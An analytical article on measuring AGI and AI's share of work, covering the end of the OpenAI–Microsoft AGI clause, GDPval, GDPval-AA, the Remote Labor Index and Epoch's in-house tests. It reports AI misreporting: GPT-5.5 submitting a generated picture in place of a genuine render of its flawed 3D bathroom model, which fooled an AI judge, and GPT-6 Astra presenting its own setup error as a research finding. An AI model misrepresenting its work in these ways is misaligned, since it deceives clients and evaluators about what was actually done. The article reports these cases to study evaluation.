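Two months later the companies changed the contract. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. The share is 20%, and the companies didn't disclose the cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped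 paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read it the same way. Brockman confirmed it in September, saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" (quoted in the newsletter Tech Trenches).

Under the April terms, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop sharing revenue early if the panel verified AGI, in return for a limit on what it could owe. Suppose OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion a year, so the 20% it owes Microsoft is $10 billion. If the panel verified AGI at the end of 2028, OpenAI might avoid paying $20 billion for 2029 and 2030 under the October terms, but would save nothing under the April terms. If the panel never verified AGI, the payments would have no stated end date under the October terms,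 but would end in 2030 under the April terms, or possibly sooner if they reached the cap.

| Version | What it measured | Who decided | Effect of an early declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Ability at work | OpenAI's nonprofit board, as of 2023 | OpenAI regains control of its technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Ability to make about $100 billion in profit, apparently as well as ability at work | Not reported | OpenAI can end certain agreements, but has to show the profit first |
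| October 2025 | The judgment of experts | An independent panel, once OpenAI declares AGI | OpenAI stops sharing revenue, but Microsoft keeps the models through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | None on the revenue share |

### Inconvenient or too vague

One explanation is that OpenAI dropped a definition that had become inconvenient. Altman played down the term while his company needed Microsoft's agreement to change a contract that depended on it. After the clause was removed, Brockman could welcome people to the "AGI era" at a product launch without having to convince a panel. Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amended deal and that remark, but acknowledges that the dates don't show anyone's motive. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, suspected a different motive. He said that calling AGI "not a useful term" helped the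 company avoid regulation, according to an August 2025 Fortune report cited by Enlightened Spectator.

The clause was mostly inconvenient for Microsoft, which weakens this explanation. If OpenAI expected to reach AGI soon, the clause was worth billions of dollars to it, yet OpenAI gave it up. OpenAI also did not move the goalposts in the strict sense, because it had not declared AGI under the contract before the terms changed, and no panel had ruled on a claim.

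The April terms immediately ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, which would have lasted until AGI under the October terms. OpenAI badly wanted this change because Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in the company, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business. Once the exclusive rights ended, OpenAI had much less to gain from declaring AGI, so it gave up fairly little by trading away the clause.

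The other explanation, that AGI was too vague to serve as a trigger in a contract, accounts for more of the history. The original wording left OpenAI's board to interpret "most economically valuable work" while billions of dollars depended on the answer. The reported profit threshold replaced that judgment with a figure, but profit is the wrong measure of AGI. Giving the final decision to a panel of experts took it away from OpenAI but didn't settle what the experts should look for. The companies then replaced AGI with calendar years and a cap, which an accountant can check. Microsoft's stated reason, that the new terms would bring "greater predictability", is believable.

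The clause became inconvenient largely because its definition of AGI was vague and somebody might soon have had to apply it. Vagueness alone can't explain the timing, because the definition was just as vague in 2019, when OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract that relied on it. They could tolerate this while AGI seemed far away and the revenue was small. By 2026 a dispute would have been extremely expensive, and it was no longer absurd to think that OpenAI might start one.

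### What became of the charter

None of this changed the charter. Willison found that its text had stayed the same since at least March 2019. OpenAI's website still carried the definition on 24 June 2026, and Tech Trenches reported in September that it remained in place. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the amended deal, repeats that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but doesn't define AGI.

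The charter defines AGI by capability, so checking whether a machine meets the definition would require comparing its work with a professional's. OpenAI has tried to do this for single tasks with its benchmark GDPval. Tech Trenches argues that the definition could be checked because "it pointed at payroll", but payrolls reflect how much AI has been deployed rather than what it can do.

The charter's promise to help a rival that gets close to AGI also still stands. It is even harder to apply than the old Microsoft contract, because OpenAI must judge up to two years in advance whether a competitor will probably build AGI, whereas the contract required someone to recognise AGI once it existed.

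## GDPval, a comparison of AI and professionals on single tasks

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to compare AI models with experienced professionals on samples of the professionals' own work. It is the closest the company has come to measuring the "economically valuable work" in its charter, though it tests single tasks rather than whole jobs. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), which was the starting point for choosing the tasks.

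Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, explain that they measured capability directly because figures for adoption and economic growth lag behind it.

### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages, considering only those whose tasks are mostly digital. They ended up with 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

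To decide which occupations were digital, GDPval used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. GPT-4o labeled each task as digital or not, and each task got a weight based on its ratings for frequency, importance and relevance. For example, a task rated 3.5 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 80 out of 100 for relevance would get a weight of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.7. An occupation counted as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total weight, so up to 40% of the weight can come from non-digital tasks, which GDPval doesn't test.

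OpenAI chose the occupations partly by their wages, but wages don't affect how much each occupation counts. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published a "gold" subset of 220, five per occupation, and used it for its main results. An automation fraction based on the gold subset would therefore give each occupation a weight of 1/44, however many people work in it. The subset involves 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 more specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted.

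### What a task looks like

People who do these jobs wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had produced. They needed at least four years' experience, and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of the applicants. At least three reviewers then checked each task, including one from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could complete it with the information provided.

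A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. In the gold subset, the median task takes a professional five hours and is worth about $175 at the occupation's median wage. The longest takes 100 hours.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the published requests, for an audio and video technician who works with a touring band. The band's management needs a stage plot, a one-page diagram that tells each venue where everything goes. The request describes what each of the five musicians needs:

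- The two main singers listen through earpieces, so the signal from each of their microphones has to go both to the earpiece and to the venue's sound desk. They also want to hear their vocals through the speakers in front of them.
- The drummer sings but doesn't use an earpiece, and needs a speaker at about the ten o'clock position that carries both singers' voices.
- The guitarist doesn't sing, and wants a speaker that plays the guitar.
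- The bass player wants a microphone for occasional banter, and also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box.

The technician has to draw all this as a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, label everything, list the inputs and outputs side by side, and number the speakers anticlockwise from stage right. The request also lists the microphones to leave out because the venue will handle them.

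To get this right, the technician has to work out from the descriptions which sound goes to which speaker, then fit the result legibly on one page. A mistake could leave a singer unable to hear. GDPval tests only the drawing, while a working technician would also have to find out what the drummer likes, notice when the guitarist changes their mind, and adjust the plan when a venue has only three speakers.

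### How the grading works

A grader from the same occupation sees the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 9 comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

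Because ties count in the model's favour, two equally good workers can both score above 50%. If graders called 20% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, each worker would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. A model that scores just above 50% may therefore still be slightly worse than professionals. Such a score also doesn't show that the model can "outperform" people, the standard in OpenAI's charter, because the rate includes ties.

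Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders also disagreed with each other fairly often. Two graders scored 100% if they reached the same verdict, 50% if only one called a tie, and 0% if they picked opposite winners. Average agreement on this scale was 71%, compared with the 50% expected if graders had picked winners by coin toss.

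### Results from 2025 and 2026

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in the original study, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The headline of Axios' launch report, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), went further than this result, since graders preferred the human's work in more than half of the comparisons.

OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025, and the highest figure since then is 84.9% for GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

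| Model | Reported | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 12.5% |
| o3 | September 2025 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The first three figures come from a cost analysis that defines them as wins alone. They appear to include ties, however, because GPT-4o's figure is almost identical to its usually quoted win-or-tie rate of 12.4%. The April 2026 figures come from a table that doesn't name the graders. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* warns that OpenAI's comparisons with other companies' models are limited, because several benchmarks have no figures for competitors.

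Small differences between models don't mean much, because with only 220 tasks, chance could easily move a rate near 85% by about two points. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 82.3%, slightly below that of the ordinary GPT-5.5, probably doesn't mean that it is worse at office work. But chance can't explain a rise from 39% to 85%. OpenAI reportedly left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so it isn't clear how much further the rate has risen.

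The rate partly measures presentation. In the original study, GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, while Claude Opus 4.1 was better at layout, and Claude won more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 48% for PowerPoint presentations and 46% for PDFs, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5's was 22%. It is odd that language models do worst at plain text, but Patwardhan and colleagues note that the tasks and occupations also differ between formats.

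Some early failures were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that told the model to convert its files to images and look at them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. A client would care about black squares, so it's fair to penalise them, but some of the improvement in GDPval scores may come from fixes like this rather than better professional judgement.

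### Why 70% is not 70% of work

A win-or-tie rate of 70% on GDPval doesn't mean that AI could do 70% of the work, partly because GDPval covers only digital tasks. If 60% of an occupation's tasks were digital and a system matched professionals on 70% of those, it would match them on 42% of the occupation's tasks, even if GDPval sampled the digital ones perfectly.

A 70% win rate is also an average. A model might win every comparison on seven tasks out of ten and lose every comparison on the rest, so an employer could give it those seven. Or it might have a 70% chance of winning on every task, so the employer couldn't rely on it for any of them without checking. The actual results were between these two cases, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates varied a lot between occupations and were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours.

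Checking takes time, and they worked out how much. Suppose a professional asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the task from scratch if the model's version isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time the review takes, *w* is the win rate and *H* is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so it was 90 times faster than the professional. But with a win rate of 39%, the whole procedure took about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. With GPT-4o it took longer than if the professional had never asked.

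If GPT-5.5 took as long as GPT-5 and the review still took 109 minutes, a win rate of 84.9% would bring the total down to about 175 minutes, or 43% of the professional's original time. That would have a large effect on an office. Even with a model that never lost, the work would still take 28% of the original time, nearly all of it spent on checking.

This calculation may underestimate the savings because it does not account for people reviewing each other's work, or for professionals often correcting a weak draft instead of starting again. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's, and the experts most often judged them acceptable but not as good as the human's.

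The formula also leaves out the harm done by serious mistakes, as does the win-or-tie rate. A deliverable that loses because it lacks a helpful detail counts the same as one that recommends fraud or misdiagnoses a patient. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losses as bad or catastrophic, and about 3% as catastrophic. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, roughly one in 55 of its deliverables was catastrophic. At that rate, an employee who handed in one deliverable each workday would hand in a catastrophic one about every eleven weeks. Newer models may do better, but a higher win-or-tie rate wouldn't show it, because a model can win more often and still fail just as badly when it loses.

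GDPval also leaves out responsibility for the work, because each task ends when the model submits the file. A professional who sends out a contract has to answer the client's questions about it, revise it when the other side objects, and take the blame if it's wrong.

### The defence of single tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call GDPval an initial cut of knowledge work. It excludes manual labour and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. They also acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is. The paper's 2025 abstract described its subject as "real-world economically valuable tasks", which the conference version (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) narrowed to "knowledge-work tasks".

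GDPval tested the effect of context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts didn't say where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Experts rated 89% of the original gold-subset tasks as well specified by the standards of their occupation, and fewer than 3% as overspecified, so the original prompts aren't unusually detailed for written requests. But many requests at work are only a sentence or two from someone who assumes the recipient already knows the rest.

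Patwardhan and colleagues defend GDPval mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Many benchmarks resemble academic exams and test how hard a question a model can answer, whereas GDPval uses tasks that somebody would pay for and ties each one to the hours and wages it would take. This is a good argument for using GDPval as a benchmark, since exams leave out much of what a job involves. Different companies' models can attempt the same tasks, and outsiders can repeat the test because OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them. However, the score doesn't measure what share of the economy's work AI can do, and Patwardhan and colleagues don't claim that it does.

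### GDPval-AA and its change of anchor

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the 220 published tasks for a separate benchmark called GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA uses AI judges instead of professionals and compares models mainly with each other, though people sometimes quote the two benchmarks as if they were the same.

In the first version, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains, two models responded to the same request and a third, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which had done better. Artificial Analysis turned the results into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. If two competitors have ratings *A* and *B*, the first should win with probability

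1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A competitor is expected to win 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating, and about 91% of the time with a 400-point lead. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change these percentages. To give the ratings definite values, someone has to fix one competitor's rating, called the anchor.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a second version that set human performance at 1000, replaced the single judge with a panel of models from different companies, and let models take up to 250 steps on a task instead of 100. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 1890 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 3 June, scored 1638 on the new scale. GPT-5.5 fell from 1769 to 1531.

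For a few months, the ratings showed how far each model was from human performance. By the Elo formula, GPT-5.5's 531-point lead over the human means it should win about 95% of the time. OpenAI reported 84.9% for the same model, even with ties included. Different tools and settings might explain some of the gap, and so might the AI judges, if AI models tend to prefer work by AI models. Patwardhan and colleagues found a bias of this kind in their GPT-5-based automated grader, which agreed less with human experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models. A panel of judges from several companies should reduce favouritism towards any one company's models, but it might not help if all the judges prefer AI work to human work. According to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, criticised both the use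 of AI judges and the unclear basis of the human rating.

Artificial Analysis used the human anchor until September 2026. According to its methodology page, version 2.1 instead fixes the score of a Chinese AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum setting, at 1600. This version also uses a new statistical method that accounts for differences in the judges' reliability. The tasks didn't change, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

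DeepSeek's model had scored 1632 on Artificial Analysis's previous scale, so the new scores look similar to the old ones. But subtracting 1000 from a new score does not give a model's lead over a human professional, because the human is no longer fixed at 1000 and the new method may have stretched or compressed the scale. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, leads with 1866. By the ordinary Elo formula, it should beat DeepSeek's model about 82% of the time.

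Artificial Analysis's notes on the change don't give a reason, but a plausible technical one is that when one competitor wins nearly every match, a small change in the results makes a large difference to the rating. If a model's win rate against the human rose from 97.5% to 98.5%, its lead would grow by about 90 points, whereas a rise from 50% to 51% would add only seven. An anchor closer to the other competitors gives steadier ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues had listed a similar change among the benchmark's advantages, saying that stronger models could one day replace the human baseline so that the test would have no upper limit.

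The change matters little to a company deciding which model to buy. But it removed the only number on the leaderboard that referred to people, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether AI can do people's work. Future rises in GDPval-AA scores will show only that models are improving relative to a particular AI model. The change didn't make a standard for AGI stricter, since nobody had claimed that 1000 points amounted to AGI, and the new anchor doesn't make any model look worse than its rivals.

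Artificial Analysis also came to rely less on GDPval-AA. The test made up 20% of the company's overall index of AI models in June 2026 and 10% by September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming". Artificial Analysis lists GDPval-AA as not private, and developers could train their models on GDPval's published tasks. In October the company dropped GDPval-AA from the index, though it still runs the test separately. The largest test of office work in the index is now AA-Briefcase, which draws its tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of files.

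## The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's test on its own jobs

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often AI can complete a whole freelance project to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, released it in October 2025 with Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. At the time, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tested AI on its own staff's work. In November 2026, none of the six models it tried met the standard it expects of employees.

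### Projects with a price

Most projects in the RLI are jobs that freelancers had already done. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. This produced 550 projects, many of which they dropped during review. They added about 40 from elsewhere, mostly digital work they found online whose makers agreed to take part. The final set has 240 projects.

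Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's deliverable. The professionals also reported their hours and prices. Together the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the mean was 28.9 hours because some projects took more than 100.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including product design, architecture, animation, audio, game development and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety describes three of them:

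- Rebuild a client's engagement ring as a 3D model with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, and make photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.
- Make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company to accompany a recorded voiceover.
- Turn a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements into a floor plan with dimensions, some options for the furniture, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

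Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, such as local photography, and work that involves dealing with people, such as tutoring and customer service. They also excluded work that takes time to show results, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that judges can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end software. Each brief contains enough information to finish the project. Freelancers also have to find clients and work out what they want, so completing an RLI project is only part of a freelancer's job.

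The Remote Labor Index compares AI with experienced but low-paid freelancers. On average, the 358 freelancers had done 89 jobs on Upwork and earned $23,364 for 2,341 hours of work, or about $10 an hour.

### How judges decide whether a client would accept the work

Three trained human judges compare the AI's deliverable for each project with the professional's and score it from 1 to 3, and the majority decides. A 1 means a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work. A 2 means a reasonable client would accept it and it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does. A 3 means a reasonable client would accept it and it is better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

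Mazeika and colleagues tried a detailed checklist for each project but found that work could satisfy it and still look unprofessional, especially in design. So they ask judges for one overall judgement, with a written reason. Unlike GDPval's graders, who see unlabelled work, the RLI's judges know which deliverable the AI made, because they use the professional's as their reference. This might make them judge the AI's work more harshly.

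Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page where Scale AI's research arm publishes the results, reports 94.4% agreement among the judges. But two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure therefore doesn't show how well judges agree on projects that come close to passing.

The automation rate counts every project equally, whatever it cost, but Mazeika and colleagues also measure results in money. Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do only the first, for $10. The automation rate is 33%. The AI has earned $100 out of a possible $1,000, or 10%. Buying all three projects by the cheapest method would cost $910 instead of $1,000, a saving of 9%. Mazeika and colleagues call this percentage saving "autoflation".

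### From six projects to 38

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three results date from July 2026. Scale Labs gives no margin of error for the automation rate. If the projects are a sample of freelance work, the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance, but Fable 5's lead over both is harder to explain by chance.

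The Center for AI Safety first published a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The score would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22. Both scores correspond to 35 projects passed. A score of 15.8% on all 240 projects corresponds to 38 passed, so the model apparently passed three of the remaining 22.

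In the original tests, AI agents succeeded mostly at audio work, images such as logos, report writing and finding data. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failed projects were poor quality, with drawings and models that looked childlike, for example, and 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early. It also found that 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as when a house changed shape between views. Some projects failed in several ways, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

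Newer models produce work that looks better but still contains mistakes. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but a close look showed that the model had simplified the prongs that hold the stone. The Center for AI Safety judged that none of Fable 5's deliverables for the ring, the advertisement or the bathroom would pass as finished work.

### Better models or better set-ups

The 2025 and 2026 tests used different setups as well as different models. In 2025, agents worked either through typed commands or by controlling a mouse and keyboard, with a limit of $30 per project, and Scale Labs reported whichever result was better. For the July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's coding agent, Claude Code or Codex CLI, and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Each model had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to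 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics chip when the project needed one. The spending limit rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per piece of text processed.

The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The Center says this improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

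We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from better models. Testing Opus 4.6 in the new set-up would have helped. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code with a critic and the same tools. Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects, probably mostly because it is the better model. Its budget was three times as large, but this was partly to cover its higher prices.

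Anyone measuring what share of work AI can do has good reason to count the whole set-up, because an employer would use the best one available. But cost then matters too. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so an agent that spent its full $150 budget on one of them would save the client at most $50, not counting the cost of checking the work.

### An AI judge and a faked bathroom

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both deliverables in the appropriate applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The designers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier systems, close to the 3.3% that human judges had accepted. Then they used it to judge work by two newer models.

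| Model | Human judges | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

With other reasonable settings, the AI judge still overestimated the two models by factors of roughly 3 and 2.5. These figures imply that it accepted at least 28 of GPT-5.5's projects that people had rejected.

In the bathroom project, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model of the redesigned room. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual model was misshapen and had no surface detail. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges often can't do that reliably, because it takes the same skill with professional software that AI workers lack.

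The critic may have made the problem worse. The newer models revised their work until this AI reviewer approved it, so the remaining errors were more likely to be ones that AI reviewers miss. The designers had set the judge's strictness using work from the earlier systems, which had no critic.

The AI judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match), so it can help show which model is better. GDPval-AA uses AI judges mainly for this purpose. But the judge can't be trusted to measure an automation fraction, and its errors were largest for the newest models, which people most want to measure.

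### Epoch's own work

In February 2026, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from data he supplied. The article looked fine on the surface but had so many problems with style and accuracy that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, could copy only part of an article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter, and had particular trouble with the footnotes. Ho estimated a 50% chance that AI could do the copying by mid-2028, and the same chance that it could do the writing by around the end of that year.

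Epoch then extended the experiment to more of its regular work and called the results the Epoch Automation Reports. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which fall into five categories and include graphic design, planning research projects and running pilot experiments. The models have to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's employees do. Epoch scores each result against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

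In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

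GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and someone who read only the final report might have believed it. A failure in graphic design was much easier to spot. Although Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, the model crammed so much information into one graph that it was hard to read.

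Epoch removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes the test more useful for finding what AI still can't do. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay well below 100% while AI takes over a growing share of Epoch's work, as with farm machinery and the current year's task basket. A score that included the removed tasks would show this progress.

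The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including those two. None met the employee standard, even though they included the two top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch is one small organisation, and another employer might accept work that it would reject. But the people who set Epoch's standard also have to use the work, which is true of few benchmarks.

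Partial credit can also complicate results on Agents' Last Exam, which has 122 professional tasks that each take several steps. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a new record for GPT-6.2 Astra, 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, so the best score rose by at most that much between September and November 2026. OpenAI also claims a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that these scores give partial credit. It adds that Fable 5.2's score covers only 113 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine where a fallback model was used. A rise of five points could mean that a model finished more tasks, or that it got further through tasks it still didn't finish.

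### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but passed only 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Since both results are for the same model, the gap must be due to differences between the tests.

Errors can compound over a long piece of work. If a project has *n* steps and each goes right with probability *p*, the chance that they all go right is *pⁿ*, provided the errors are independent and nobody fixes them. For 20 steps, that chance is 36% when each step is 95% reliable and 82% when each is 99% reliable. TechRadar's *What if we treated the Nvidia GB10 as an employee* reports a small example, in which a technology site automated its requests for readership figures. Each request needed several calls to an AI model, so small inaccuracies added up. Larger models got more than 99.9% of steps right, and errors in the whole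 process fell from weekly to roughly once a year.

The Center for AI Safety found that the pass rate on the RLI stays about the same or rises slightly as the professional's hours increase. If compounding errors were the main reason for low scores, it should fall. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a professional does quickly. A person's hours are an imperfect proxy for the number of steps a machine needs, so the finding doesn't rule out compounding errors, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap between models and professionals.

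All-or-nothing acceptance also lowers scores. If a task had ten requirements and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. In practice, a model that meets one requirement is probably more likely to meet the others, which would raise that figure, but a model could still meet 65% of requirements on average without finishing any task. Requiring a correct answer on every repeated attempt has a similar effect. IBTimes UK reports that on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of spreadsheet analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard, it would have been right about 91% of the time on any one attempt.

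This explains Epoch's results better than it explains the gap between GDPval and the RLI, because GDPval's graders also judge each deliverable as a whole.

The mix of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval tests skills that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, whereas the RLI has far more design, video and 3D work. Suppose a system could complete 60% of writing and data projects but only 5% of design projects. It would score 49% on a test made up of 80% writing and data projects and 20% design projects, but only 16% if those shares were reversed.

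Another reason models do worse at real jobs is missing context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, an article on GDPval's first results, said that models succeeded when the request included everything they needed. They seemed to do less well in occupations where people build up connections slowly or have to work out what a client really wants. Missing context could explain some of the failures in Epoch's test, where models had to gather the context themselves. It can't explain much of the RLI's low scores, because the RLI's briefs and files contain what the freelancer needed.

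OpenAI now has an internal test called GDPval v2, which uses long tasks from real projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI published the scores by field and task length, they could help separate the effect of longer tasks from the effect of a different mix of fields.

### Whether freelance projects represent knowledge work

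Design work makes up a large share of the RLI, but most lawyers, accountants and managers don't sell finished projects on Upwork, and few of them ever make a 3D model. An AI could do most of their work and still fail most of the RLI. The RLI also leaves out back-end software, which may lower AI's scores because coding is one of its strengths.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that earlier benchmarks had the opposite bias. Freelancers sell many kinds of work, but those tests concentrated on software, research and writing, where AI models already did fairly well. The RLI's mix is much closer to the mix of work on Upwork, and its projects take about as long as a random sample of jobs there. Mazeika and colleagues concede that their filtering shifted the mix slightly.

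The reply successfully defends the RLI as a sample of freelance projects, but it doesn't show that freelance projects are typical of remote work, most of which employees do for a salary. The Center for AI Safety therefore overstates its case when it writes that the trend "directly captures" how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing. Epoch's results partly address this gap, because research, data analysis and writing are plainly knowledge work, and models still fell short of the standard there. But meeting 65% of the requirements is much closer to success than most of the childlike drawings and truncated videos of 2025 were.

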